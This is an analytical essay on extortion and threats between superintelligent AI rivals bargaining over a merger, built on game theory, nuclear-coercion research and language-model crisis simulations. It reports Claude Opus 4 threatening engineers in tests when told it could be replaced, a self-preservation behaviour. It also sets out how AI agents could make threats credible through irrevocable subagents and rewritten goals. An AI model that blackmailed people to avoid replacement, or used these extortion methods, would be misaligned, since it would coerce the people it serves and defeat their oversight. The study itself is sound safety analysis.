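Now suppose A has a button that lowers B's payoff by 1, whatever B does, without affecting A's own payoff. If A moves first and presses it, B's alternative falls to −0.5 and B will settle for less. But the total they share also drops, from 1.2 to 0.2. A can keep 0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.7, the same as before, because the harm reduces the total and B's alternative by the same amount. Diffractor proved that giving the parties buttons of this type, of any strength, changes nobody's ROSE value. This property is desirable because a party that concedes to threats gives others a reason to acquire the means to make them.

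The drawback is that some parties who do good get little for it. In the example of the $1 sacrifice, the player who can make it gets a ROSE value of $0, because doing nothing is her best option alone. The other player compensates her for her dollar and keeps the whole $2 of surplus. Her option to make him lose $11 would not change this, which is the purpose of the rule, but she might still think the coco value's even split was fairer.

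A more serious weakness, which Diffractor acknowledges, is that the proof covers only harm that falls on the target whatever the target does, while a disvalue threat is conditional. Suppose A can instead commit to join only a successor devoted entirely to A's goals, and to give up 0.01 to harm B by 1 if B refuses. Refusal now leaves B at −0.5 and acceptance leaves it at 0, so B accepts. Because the harm never happens, it doesn't reduce the total, and A, moving first, gets the full 1.2. If B moves first, A still gets only 0.5. Averaged over the two orders, A gets 0.85 and B gets 0.35.

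The ROSE value limits what a threat can gain but does not neutralise it. In either order, no party can get more than the best payoff open to it in the original game. Once A's threat is bad enough to make B prefer total surrender, making it worse gains A nothing. Under the coco value, a worse threat keeps gaining A more until there is nothing left to take. Under the ROSE value, B also benefits from the order in which it moves first. If both parties could make conditional threats, each would take everything when it moved first, and the result would be the same on average as tossing a coin for the entire merger.

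The table compares the rules on the running example, where A commits 0.01 at a ratio of 100 and B makes no threat. All figures are illustrative.

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Nash, with no threat by either side | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Nash, with A's threat | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| Coco value | 1.10 | 0.11 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, with payments limited to what the merger produces | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Even odds of victory, if a loser can do no harm | 0.60 | 0.60 |
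| ROSE value, if the harm would fall on B whatever it did | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| ROSE value, with a conditional threat | 0.85 | 0.35 |

Conditional threats are hard to exclude partly because they can look just like a polluter's request for payment to pollute less. A rule that paid nothing in either case would be unfair to a polluter who had to give up a profitable process. Diffractor's rule gives the threatening party roughly what it stood to gain from the action, regardless of how much the action would have hurt. That seems a sensible compromise where the party had a real use for the action, but A has no use for suffering.

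When value isn't freely divisible, a bargaining problem can have several ROSE points, and the parties need some further way to choose among them. Diffractor had also not proved that such a point always exists in games of this kind. Diffractor later reported finding a different rule that provably avoids the problem with conditional threats, but said it still needed a lot of work.

### Why a strong threatener would accept such a rule

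A rule can't limit threats if the party with the best threats won't agree to the rule. A gets 1.095 under the Nash rule and at most 0.85 under the ROSE value, so it prefers the Nash rule. A would also prefer the Nash rule to a simpler agreement to bargain from a disagreement point that excludes threats by definition, which would limit A to 0.6. The two parties would have to bargain over which rule to use, and A could use its threat there too.

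The strongest argument for restraint is that talks sometimes fail. Suppose they have a 5% chance of failing, and that the parties carry out their threats when that happens. The table shows each party's expected payoff, with A's first, if both have ratios of 100 and can either commit 0.01 or make no threat.

| | B makes no threat | B threatens |
|---|---|---|
| **A makes no threat** | 0.595, 0.595 | 0.075, 1.065 |
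| **A threatens** | 1.065, 0.075 | 0.545, 0.545 |

When both rivals can threaten, both would be better off if neither did. But each does better by threatening, whatever the other does, so neither will hold back without an assurance that the other will too. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a binding rule against rewarding threats would solve it. Agents that can bind themselves to threats might well be able to bind themselves to such a rule.

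However, the argument depends on the threats being nearly equal. If A's ratio stays at 100 and the talks have a 5% chance of failing, A prefers a contest of threats to a ban on them once B's ratio drops below about 90. With a 20% chance of failure, the threshold is about 66. If A abhors nothing, it has no reason to want a ban, since it loses very little even when the talks fail. The parties are therefore less likely to agree on a threat-resistant rule the more one of them needs protection from the other's advantage.

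They might also settle on a rule before either knows which of them will have the better threats. In the illustration, an agent equally likely to be the sole threatener or the sole target would expect 0.57, compared with 0.595 if neither side could profit from threats, so it would choose the rule. But an AI that wants only paperclips already knows that nobody can threaten it with suffering. It would therefore have to accept the rule before its goals were settled, or its designers would have to accept the rule for it.

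The remaining possibility is that B insists on ROSE terms. If A believes B will merge only on those terms, A should accept, because it gets 0.85 with the deal and 0.49 without one. But by the same reasoning, B should give way if A insists on the Nash terms, because B gets 0.105 with that deal and −0.5 without one.

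## Why creating what a rival abhors can be cheaper than destroying what it wants

The running example assumes an invented harm-to-cost ratio of 100 for A's threat. Whether rivals could find threats with ratios that high depends on how the threatener uses the resources it commits and on what the target cares about.

### Counting the harm and the cost

Let one unit of value be what an agent gets from putting one unit of resources to the use it values most. If A ruins a unit of B's resources, B loses the one unit of value it would have made with them. If A has to use up a unit of its own resources to do so, the ratio of B's loss to A's is 1, and the threat gains A nothing.

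Destruction can be cheaper than that. Tobias Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives a simple case. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and Alice has a button that costs her $500 and destroys all of Bob's money, so the ratio of damage to cost is 20. At that ratio, A could destroy B's entire half of the resources for 0.025. The Nash rule would then give A about 0.84 from the merger and B about 0.36. But A could not threaten more destruction than this, because B would have nothing left to lose. B could also defend its half, which would raise A's costs.

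Now suppose A uses its own resources to create what B abhors. B's loss depends on how bad B considers the worst use of a unit of resources, compared with how good it considers the best use. If B thinks the worst use is as bad as the best use is good, B loses one unit for each unit A uses, and the ratio is 1 again. If B thinks the worst use is 100 times as bad as the best use is good, B loses 2.5 instead of 0.5 when A uses the same 0.025. Defending its own half doesn't help B, because A needs only the resources in A's half.

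In *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say that threats of harm give more leverage for the same sacrifice, but they present this as an impression and don't derive it. This arithmetic supports their claim only if the target's aversion is strong enough that creating what it abhors does more harm than the most efficient available weapon would with the same resources, and a ratio of 1 is too low for that.

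Threatening to withhold a good is weaker still. If A refuses to make something B would like, B still has its original fallback of 0.5, which is what it would have had without A. Human extortionists might sometimes prefer to withhold goods anyway because, as MacAskill and Moorhouse note, the law today offers far less recourse against such threats.

### Which values are exposed

The most obvious targets are agents that weigh bads more heavily than goods. If someone would give up 100 days of happiness to avoid one day of agony, a threatener can expect the threat of one day of agony to give as much leverage as the threat of destroying 100 days of happiness. An agent that weighs happiness and suffering equally might also be exposed, because some bads could take far fewer resources to create than any goods that would make up for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise this possibility, but nobody knows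 how many resources a superintelligence would need to create the most resource-efficient goods and bads.

Agents are also exposed if their values are bounded above but not below, meaning that there is a limit to how good things can get for them but none to how bad. Suppose B holds half of all resources but could get nearly everything it wants from a tenth. B would lose almost nothing by handing over the other four-tenths, so even a modest threat might persuade it to do so. If B subtracts bads from goods before applying the limit, it can offset a moderate harm by producing more good than it needs, but if it counts them separately, no amount of extra good makes up for the harm.

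A threatener also gains leverage over agents whose concern for distant strangers grows in proportion to their number. Many people would be distressed by one suffering child but not much more distressed by a thousand, so threatening more victims soon adds little pressure. For an agent with proportional concern, twice as many victims are twice as bad, however large the threat becomes. According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, values on this cosmic scale are very rare today but unusually common among altruists. They add that people with the correct moral view may be less likely to threaten others, and so could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody ever carried out a threat.

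Agents that only want more of something, like the paperclip maximiser, are much less exposed to these threats. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that some people in the future might want to own galaxies as collector's items. A threatener can take or ruin a collector's galaxies but can do nothing worse. Selfishness does not always give this protection, though. Someone who wants to create thousands of blissful copies of themselves would presumably hate for any copies to suffer. Someone who wants more galactic art installations than a rival loses whenever the rival builds one.

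### Baumann's three conditions

A high ratio is not enough for extortion to work. Baumann suggests, as a rule of thumb, that three conditions have to hold:

- The threatener would gain more from success than it would lose by carrying out the threat.
- The target would lose less by giving in than it would lose on top of that by refusing.
- The threat would hurt the target more than the threatener.

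Suppose Alice demands $1,000, twice the $500 that pressing the button would cost her. Giving in would cost Bob $1,000, and refusing would cost him $10,000. All three conditions hold. If she demanded $9,000, refusing would cost Bob only $1,000 more than paying, so he might as well refuse. If the button cost her $5,000, she would be risking $5,000 to gain $1,000.

When the target's payment is worth the same to both sides, the conditions on gains and losses require the demand to be more than the threat costs and less than half the harm the threat does. For Alice, that means between $500 and $5,000. Such a demand exists only if the harm is more than twice the cost.

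The table applies the conditions to A and B, using illustrative figures. If A makes no threat, they merge and each gets 0.6. If A makes a threat, it demands the share the Nash rule would then give it. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, both also lose the merger.

| Resources A commits | A's gain from success ÷ A's loss from failure (should be above 1) | B's loss from giving in ÷ B's further loss from refusing (should be below 1) | B's loss from failure ÷ A's loss from failure (should be above 1) |
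|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 2.9 |
| 0.010 | 4.5 | 0.82 | 10 |
| 0.050 | 4.0 | 0.13 | 34 |

The last column is below 100 because each side also loses the 0.1 it would have gained from merging if a threat fails. The smallest threat is not quite worth making, since A would risk 0.102 to gain 0.099. The largest threat is less attractive to A than the middle one because A's risk keeps growing with the size of the threat, but B can give up no more than the whole merger. Baumann likewise doubted that threateners would always choose the biggest threat available, and his *Research priorities for preventing threats* lists how they would choose the size as an open question.

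### Why ordinary protections are weak in a merger

Extortion is fairly rare in everyday life, although many people could easily hurt others. Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* discusses what makes extortion easier or harder. Superintelligent rivals negotiating a merger would lack several of the usual protections against it.

One protection is the ability to retaliate. Suppose Bob has a button that would destroy $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Carrying out her threat would now cost Alice $2,500 and Bob $11,000, so the ratio of his loss to hers falls from 20 to 4.4. Her possible loss is five times what it was and exceeds the $1,000 she is demanding.

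In the running example, if B could ruin everything A had left without losing anything itself, A would risk 0.6 to gain 0.25. This fails Baumann's test, although the Nash rule would still give A the extra 0.25. A cautious threatener might therefore hold back where the Nash rule predicts a threat. But Baumann warns that preparing counterthreats may look just like preparing threats, and can escalate a conflict.

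Shared values are a more peaceful protection, and even a small overlap does a lot to limit the most extreme threats. Suppose A's aversion to suffering is a hundredth as strong as B's. A then loses 0.01 in resources and another 0.01 in distaste by carrying out its threat, and the ratio of B's loss to A's falls from 100 to 50. If A's aversion were a tenth as strong as B's, the ratio would fall to about 9. Even if A lost nothing in resources, the ratio could never exceed 100 in the first case or 10 in the second.

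Targets can also protect themselves by hiding what they care about, so that a threatener can't find the most effective threat, or by holding wealth that is useless to anyone else. If Bob had a PhD instead of money, Alice could threaten to erase it but would have nothing to demand from him. Neither approach works well in a merger, because B has to reveal its goals so that the successor can pursue them, and B's matter and energy are useful for almost any goal.

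Extortionists usually have to worry about their reputations, because people they have threatened may refuse to trade with them later. If two agents merge and no other powerful agents are watching, neither has a reputation to protect.

*Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, an essay on LessWrong, compares threatening to harm someone with threatening to wreck a deal. When many potential targets are watching, a threat of harm is much stronger, because hurting one person who refuses frightens the others, whereas wrecking one deal drives other partners away. Between two superpowers with no comparable rivals, the essay treats the two tactics as essentially the same, since neither side can leave the contest and there is no clear default. A merger of two lone rivals resembles the superpower case, so any advantage that threats of harm have there must come from the harm-to-cost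 ratio rather than from an audience.

Finally, Baumann thinks legal prosecution and other forms of retaliation may be one of the main reasons extortion is somewhat rare. Two superintelligences might have no authority above them to prosecute a threat. Other agents could still punish the threatener, but Baumann points out that they may not care about the particular harm if the target's values are rare. Such a target is safer if others object to extortion itself.

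### Objections to the argument

Conventional threats might take fewer resources and be more persuasive than threats to create disvalue. *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), imagines someone telling the US president that a vast number of simulated beings will suffer unless he obeys. The president would think the person was crazy, but he would worry about a threat to an identifiable American, whose suffering might affect his chances of re-election. Even a philosopher who cares about simulated minds has a family, a career and a body that an extortionist could threaten.

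This is a good objection when the target is human. A superintelligent rival may have no family or career, and the closest thing to a conventional threat against it is a threat to its resources. That may well be enough if B cares mostly about resources, or if A has a weapon that takes little enough to build and use. But if B strongly abhors something, threatening its resources gives A less leverage than threatening to create what it abhors.

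Many agents would also be indifferent to simulated minds. Against them the ratio is zero, and a threatener would have to find another target or another threat. But Baumann expects extortionists to pick the target they judge most vulnerable, so widespread indifference doesn't protect the few who care. MacAskill and Moorhouse see an opportunity for trade in this difference. If most people care little about the welfare of digital beings and improving it takes few resources, the minority who do care could pay the others to improve it considerably. Threats against that minority might also require little sacrifice, because people who don't care about digital beings would not mind mistreating them.

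B might doubt that A's victims would really suffer. B can't inspect minds that don't exist yet, and A might prefer to build something that only appears to suffer, if that takes fewer resources. The sources on extortion do little to resolve this. Baumann discusses a related problem for the threatener, which is that the target may pretend to comply and then secretly sabotage what the threatener wants.

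Doubt about whether the victims would suffer weakens a threat proportionally. If B thinks there is a 5% chance that they would, a ratio of 100 falls to 5, and A would have to commit 0.3 instead of about 0.012 to win the whole merger. A would lose this large part of its half if the talks failed, so doubt makes extreme demands much riskier, though it doesn't make threats useless. A superintelligence that understands minds well might also have fewer doubts than a human would.

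### Whether to discuss such threats openly

The Forum post argues that a superintelligence would not need to get the idea of such threats from humans, contrary to MacAskill and Moorhouse's worry that learning about threats can make them more likely. Religions threatened people with eternal torment millennia ago, drug cartels threaten people's families today, and a superintelligence will have read about all of this. Secrecy would therefore achieve little, while openness would bring more people to work on a problem that a small closed group is unlikely to solve.

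A commenter replied that these arguments had merit but weren't new, and recommended roughly the current level of caution. The commenter worried more about one person deciding to publish, and mentioned the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several people can act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefits is likely to act, even if most of the others think it's a mistake. The commenter also noted that public debate may lean towards openness, because cautious people would have to discuss the sensitive details to make their case. The writer answered that private conversations with several people had not produced a convincing counterargument.

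Recent evidence suggests a different risk, that text about AI behaving badly makes AI systems more inclined to behave badly. Euronews (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4, a model made by Anthropic, sometimes threatened engineers in pre-release tests when told that it could be replaced. Anthropic believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation, and says that its later models never resorted to blackmail.

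Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the general idea by training small language models from scratch on web text, changing only the material about AI. They then asked the models to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios involving issues such as deception and power-seeking. Models trained on ordinary web text chose the bad action 45% of the time. This fell to 31% with most of the text about AI removed, and rose to 51% with invented documents about misbehaving AIs added as about 1% of the training data.

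The added documents had a limited effect. They made no difference on questions from sources they didn't cover, and after further training to make the models safe and helpful, the model trained on them chose the bad action less often than the model trained on ordinary web text. None of this shows that articles on bargaining theory would make an AI more likely to extort anyone. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs lowered the rate of bad choices from 45% to 9%, which suggests that this is a better remedy than silence.

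The argument that a superintelligence will think of threats anyway is convincing when applied to the general idea. It is weaker for detailed accounts of which harms would take the fewest resources to cause, because a human extortionist or a less capable AI might not work those out alone.

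## How a superintelligent agent could make a threat believable

A threat fails if the target takes it for a bluff, even if carrying it out would do a hundred times more harm than the resources it uses up. Suppose A, in the running example with its invented numbers, says it will spend 0.01 of all resources to harm B by 1 unless B accepts a poor share of the merger. If B refuses, the talks end and A has 0.5 of all resources. Carrying out the threat would then leave A with 0.49, and it couldn't change the answer B has already given. If A cares only about its own goals, it will do nothing. B can work this out before it answers, so it refuses.

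Game theorists call a threat like this non-credible. A's gains in the earlier calculations all depend on Nash's assumption that each party commits to its threat before the bargaining starts, so A needs some way to do that.

### Schelling's remedies

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), looked for ways a party could gain by giving up some of its freedom. The simplest is to remove the option of backing down. An army that burns the bridge behind it can't retreat, and an enemy who sees this knows the army will have to fight.

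A threatener can also delegate the decision to carry out the threat to someone who won't hesitate. When extortionists hire thugs who enjoy violence, the extortionists' own reluctance matters much less.

Reputation can also make a threat believable when other potential targets are watching. Schelling noticed that a threatener facing a single target can get a similar effect by dividing a large threat into a series of smaller ones, because carrying out the first shows the target what to expect from the rest.

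Some threats are so destructive that nobody would carry them out on purpose. A state can't credibly threaten to start a nuclear war that would destroy it too, but it can take steps that make such a war more likely and leave the outcome partly to chance. Schelling compared this to two climbers roped together near a cliff. One can frighten the other by moving towards the edge, where both might slip, without threatening to jump.

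### What software agents might add

An AI agent might be able to show its rival the mechanism that will decide whether to carry out a threat, whereas a person who swears revenge can privately change their mind. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of subagents that must follow instructions others can audit. This is Schelling's delegation, with the addition that the rival can inspect the delegate's instructions. A could give such a subagent control of 1% of all resources and instruct it to create what B abhors unless B agrees to the merger by a deadline.

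To believe the threat, B would need to know that the subagent will act if B refuses, that it won't act if B agrees, and that A can't call it back. B would not need to understand A, only the subagent, which can be far simpler than a superintelligence because it has one task. The last condition looks hardest to verify, because A designed the subagent and has every reason to keep a secret way of stopping it. B would have to rule out every such way.

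Agents might also reveal their own goals. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, could show others its code. A group of AGIs could instead submit their code to a program that reports each one's utility function and nothing else. Miller and colleagues expect some of an agent's goals to leak anyway, since the agent can hide them only by acting against its own interests or at random. Coordinating this pretence would be especially hard for an agent spread across light-years.

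An agent can be worse off if others know it can't lie. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If everyone knows that the AGI can't lie, it will announce strength whenever it can, so the attacker can infer weakness from silence and destroys the castle half the time. If the AGI can lie, the attacker learns nothing from its claims and only raids the surrounding fields. By the same reasoning, once agents can prove their commitments, a threatener that offers no proof appears to be bluffing.

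Agents could go further and leave their decisions to programs that read each other's source code before acting. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study games in which each player submits such a program in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. An early program of this kind, by the economist Preston McAfee, cooperates in a prisoner's dilemma if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, they cooperate, and neither can do better by switching to another program.

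Theorists have mostly studied such programs as aids to cooperation, but a program could also be written to merge if the other program accepts a tenth and otherwise create the harm. The program responds to a refusal automatically, so the threatener has no chance to reconsider. DiGiovanni and colleagues stress how idealised the setting is. The players can read each other's code precisely, can check whether a program follows a given template, and have agreed to take part. Even then, a player can submit a program that makes its own demand and ignores everything else, and two such programs may make incompatible demands.

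### Changing one's own goals

Theorists usually expect an AGI to protect its goals from change. An AI that wants paperclips will judge any proposed new goal by how many paperclips would result, so it will usually keep its old one. Steve Omohundro pointed out an exception in 2008. An agent might give itself a desire for revenge, even revenge that sets back its other goals, and show the change to an opponent to deter an attack.

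Miller and colleagues use a simple game to illustrate how an AGI could make a threat believable by changing its utility function. Alice can be nice or mean to the AGI, which threatens to punish her if she is mean. Punishing her afterward would only waste resources, so she ignores the threat. But if the AGI visibly changes its utility function so that breaking its word is very bad by its own standards, Alice believes the threat and is nice. The AGI then gets more of what it originally wanted without punishing anyone. The same change would make a promise to reward her believable.

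The AGI benefits from changing its goals because of how Alice responds, so she has to be able to see the change, at least in part. Acting as though its goals had changed would not be enough. The AGI must also care how others treat it. An AGI that faced a few powerful rivals, such as a superintelligence negotiating a merger with another, would probably have reason to make the change, but one that had quickly become the most powerful agent around would not.

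The paper's title refers to the claim that, in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Miller and colleagues dispute this because a more intelligent agent may notice more reasons to change its goals. They accept the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment.

An AGI might modify itself either to make its blackmail believable or to deter others from blackmailing it. A blackmailer needs its victim to believe that it will do harm if the victim refuses and won't if the victim complies. Making itself honest about blackmail would achieve both. A potential victim might give itself a strong aversion to giving in, so that blackmailers would leave it alone. But Miller and colleagues concede that blackmail is hard to define. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, insisting on $80 looks like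 blackmail, but asking for $50 doesn't. A barista who withholds a latte until the customer pays $3.95 surely isn't a blackmailer. An agent with a carelessly defined aversion might refuse ordinary trades.

In the running example, A would need to change its values only enough that its dislike of breaking its word outweighed the 0.01 it would lose by carrying out the threat. If B gave in, the new dislike would never affect what A did.

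Faking the change would be even better for A, so B should look for evidence that is hard to fake. Miller and colleagues suggest that an agent might really change its goals but hide a mechanism, something like a computer virus, that restores the old ones later. The changed agent wouldn't want its old goals back, so it would spend resources searching for anything its earlier self had hidden. This search and other agents' suspicion make the change less valuable.

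An agent's ability to rewrite itself also makes its reputation matter less. An agent that breaks a promise can win back trust by visibly changing its goals, so it has less to lose by breaking one, and others will rely less on its past conduct. An agent that could make itself honest but doesn't will look dishonest, as a defendant would if he declined to cast a spell known to compel the truth.

Goal changes that each look worthwhile can add up to a disaster. In another of the paper's examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance by each weighting both goals equally. They then meet a third AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and credibly threatens war unless they adopt its goals. By their new goals, the extra thumbtacks from working together are worth more than the lost paperclips, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe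 of paperclips. It could have prevented this by making its first change conditional on never accepting a later one that would be a loss by its original goals.

### How much a low execution cost helps

Because A gives up so little by carrying out its threat, it needs less help from these devices. Suppose, again for illustration, that A demands 0.8 of the merger's 1.2, leaving B with 0.4, and that each keeps its half if the talks fail. If B refuses, it gets 0.5 when A is bluffing and −0.5 when A acts. B therefore does better by giving in if it thinks the chance that A will act is above 10%. If A instead threatens to give up 0.02 to cause a harm of 2, the threshold falls to 5%.

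A weak motive can also be enough to make A follow through. Suppose A might later meet another target that would believe A's threats only if A had punished B, and that a believed threat would then be worth 0.2 to A. If A loses 0.01 by punishing B, doing so is worthwhile when the chance of such a meeting is above 5%. If A lost 0.15, the chance would have to be above 75%.

Schelling's other remedies also work well when carrying out the threat would harm A only slightly. A could leave the decision to a random device that acts 15% of the time, reducing its average loss from a refusal to 0.0015. Or it could divide its threat into ten instalments, each harming A by 0.001 and B by 0.1. But with instalments, some of the harm happens even if B eventually gives in.

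The threat may not be credible even if A would lose little by carrying it out. If A expects no future rivals and cannot bind itself, it gains nothing by giving up even 0.01 to punish B, and B has no reason to think the chance of punishment is as high as 10%. A may also lose more than 0.01. If B refuses, A could drop the threat and still merge on even terms for 0.6. If carrying out the threat ruled out a merger, A would be left with 0.49, a loss of 0.11.

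A threat that A can make without sacrificing much also tells B little about A's determination. Theorists of coercion have often argued that threats are more convincing when making them requires a sacrifice, because a bluffer would be less willing to make it. The historical evidence for this is uncertain. *The Cost-Capitulation Paradox*, a Stanford dissertation, used more than 124,000 archival documents to catalogue the verbal threats and military mobilisations that US presidents have used since 1970 to try to compel other states. Its results cast doubt on theories that threats work because the threatener has tied its hands, spent resources or staked its reputation. However, presidents tie their hands with public statements, and an AI that had handed control to a subagent would find it much harder to back out.

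### What nuclear weapons have won

Nobody has observed threats between superintelligences, so the nearest evidence comes from states that could do each other enormous harm. Schelling distinguished threats meant to deter the target from doing something from threats meant to compel it to act. A's threat is meant to compel, because B has to hand over part of what it would otherwise get.

Sechser (2011) observed that researchers had paid far more attention to deterrence than to compellent threats, in which one state demands that another change the status quo. To correct this, he introduced a data set in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*. It covers 210 cases, according to *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of a later book by Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann.

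Sechser and Fuhrmann's *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) found in these data that threats from nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states, even after accounting for states choosing when to make threats. They argue that threats to compel work best when the challenger could take what it wants by force, or could punish the target without much harm to itself, whereas nuclear weapons are bad at conquest and using them would do the user great harm. In a later book chapter, *Standoffs*, they reported that having a larger or better nuclear arsenal than the opponent didn't help either. They argue that a challenger's survival is rarely at stake when it tries to coerce another state, so using nuclear weapons would harm it too much for the threat to be believable.

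In the same January 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization*, Matthew Kroenig found instead that states with nuclear superiority do better in crises (Center for a New American Security [CNAS], 2014). Defending the result on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, he called it "strong and unambiguous" and said it held both for all states and for nuclear-armed states alone. Sechser and Fuhrmann published a critique on the same blog and followed it in 2014 with an article titled *Nuclear Weapons Are (Still) Poor Instruments of Blackmail*.

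Kroenig used the International Crisis Behavior data set, which records how crises turned out, while Sechser and Fuhrmann counted explicit demands. A state can do well in a crisis without having made a threat, so both findings could be right. *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, an article by Sechser and Alexander Downes, supports this reading. It examined the data sets researchers had most often used to test whether democracies make more credible threats, and found that they contain few threats of any kind and don't properly measure whether threats worked.

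Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, take a middle position. They find that nuclear threats to compel have succeeded 30% of the time. In their theory, a large advantage in the ability to inflict damage helps a state when the two sides hadn't already taken it into account before the crisis. Well-informed superintelligences might take such advantages into account from the start. The stronger threatener would then get better terms without an open threat, and its success wouldn't appear in a count of open threats.

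The nuclear record gives only weak grounds for expecting disvalue threats to fail. If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, nuclear threats fail partly because carrying them out would badly damage the threatener's own interests, and a high harm-to-cost ratio reduces that problem. They also argue that threats work better when the threatener could seize what it demands, which is less favourable to A, because the power to create suffering doesn't enable it to seize B's resources. AI agents might also be able to prove that they have bound their future behaviour, which states can't do for their future leaders. The record does show that the capacity to do terrible harm often wins no concessions without a believable intention to use it.

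### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports experiments known as Project Kahn, after Herman Kahn, the strategist who described escalation as a ladder. Three language models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models announced an intention and then, without seeing the other's choice, picked one of 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announced intention.

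The models made 285 threats of the form "if you do X, I will do Y." In 77 cases, or 27%, the opponent chose a less aggressive action on the next turn. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often failed to carry them out. Claude made only 34 and followed through more consistently, but its success rate was almost the same, at 29% against 27%. After a model used nuclear weapons, the opponent de-escalated even less often, in 4 of 28 cases (14%) by one of Payne's counts and 18% of the time by another.

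When models de-escalated, they only applied milder pressure. Eight of the 30 available actions were concessions, from symbolic gestures of restraint to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The most accommodating choice any model made was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9% of all actions. By a strict definition of compliance, the threats almost never worked.

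The rules of the game explain part of this. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that gave way would therefore lose ground, whereas B in the merger example avoids a greater loss by giving way. Some scenarios also included warnings that backing down would cost the models their allies or invite challenges around the world. The 27% figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which opponents de-escalated without being threatened.

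Players sometimes escalated even when they believed each other's threats. When Claude played itself, each side rated the other as highly credible, yet they reached nuclear use by turn 4 and the game ended by turn 7. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the ratings were also high, but the game ran the full 40 turns without nuclear use. Payne's explanation is that credibility makes an opponent's behaviour predictable, so the outcome depends on what that behaviour is. Opponents trusted GPT-5.2 to hold back, and in open-ended games they exploited its restraint.

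GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. In two of the deadline games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats just before GPT-5.2 escalated sharply. In both, a random accident built into the simulation turned the escalation into all-out nuclear war. A merger also has a deadline, after which neither party can adjust, so B would be unwise to treat A's past restraint as proof that A is bluffing.

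These results transfer poorly to superintelligent agents. Payne says 21 games are too few to establish all his findings with statistical confidence, and newer models have since replaced the three he tested. The models also couldn't show each other their code, bind a successor or prove that their goals had changed, any of which might make an AI's threats believable. Each could judge the other only by its words and past actions.

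## Whether the target can refuse to give in

Suppose A has made its threat credible, so B is sure that A will carry out the harm if B refuses. B can still refuse. A has no use for suffering in itself and makes the threat only because it expects B to concede. If A knew in advance that B would never concede, it would keep its resources and bargain on ordinary terms. If everyone could predict that an agent would refuse, that agent would therefore receive no such threats and lose nothing by its refusal.

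In the running example, whose numbers are invented, the two merge and each gets 0.6 if A makes no threat. If A threatens and B concedes, A gets 1.095 and B gets 0.105. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, A gets 0.49 and B gets −0.5. A therefore gains 0.495 when the threat works and loses 0.11 when it fails, so it does better by threatening unless it is at least 82% sure that B will refuse. But A also knows that B would do better to concede once the threat is in place.

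### Choosing an act or choosing a policy

An agent that follows causal decision theory picks the act with the best effects and treats everything it can't now affect as fixed. Once A has given a subagent irrevocable orders to do the harm if B refuses, B can't change those orders. B gets 0.105 by giving in and −0.5 by refusing, so it gives in. A can predict this, so it makes the threat.

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a rule that leads to a different choice. Their agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure that others may have worked out in advance, and chooses the output that would lead to the best result, including its effect on what others predicted. They compare ignoring that effect to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. Updateless decision theory, a close relative, has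 the agent follow the policy it would have chosen before it learned what situation it was in.

One of their cases, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, involves an agent dying in a desert. A driver offers it a lift to the city in return for $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce the promise but detects lies with 99% accuracy. A causal decision theorist would gain nothing by paying once in the city, so it can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves it to die. A functional decision theorist would pay, so it gets the lift. With extortion, by contrast, it is better to be an agent that wouldn't pay.

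Suppose A predicts B's response with 99% accuracy and threatens only if it expects B to concede. If B's policy is to refuse, B gets 0.6 in the 99% of cases where A predicts this and makes no threat, and −0.5 in the rest, for an average of 0.589. If B's policy is to concede, B gets 0.105 in 99% of cases and 0.6 when A wrongly expects a refusal, for an average of 0.110. Refusing is the better policy as long as A's predictions are right more than about 69% of the time.

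A causal decision theorist could make the same calculation, and if it foresaw the threat, it would commit in advance to refusing. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if committing in advance is rational, so is acting as though one had, which doesn't require the foresight and resources that committing does. On this view, the two theories differ only over threats that B did not prepare for.

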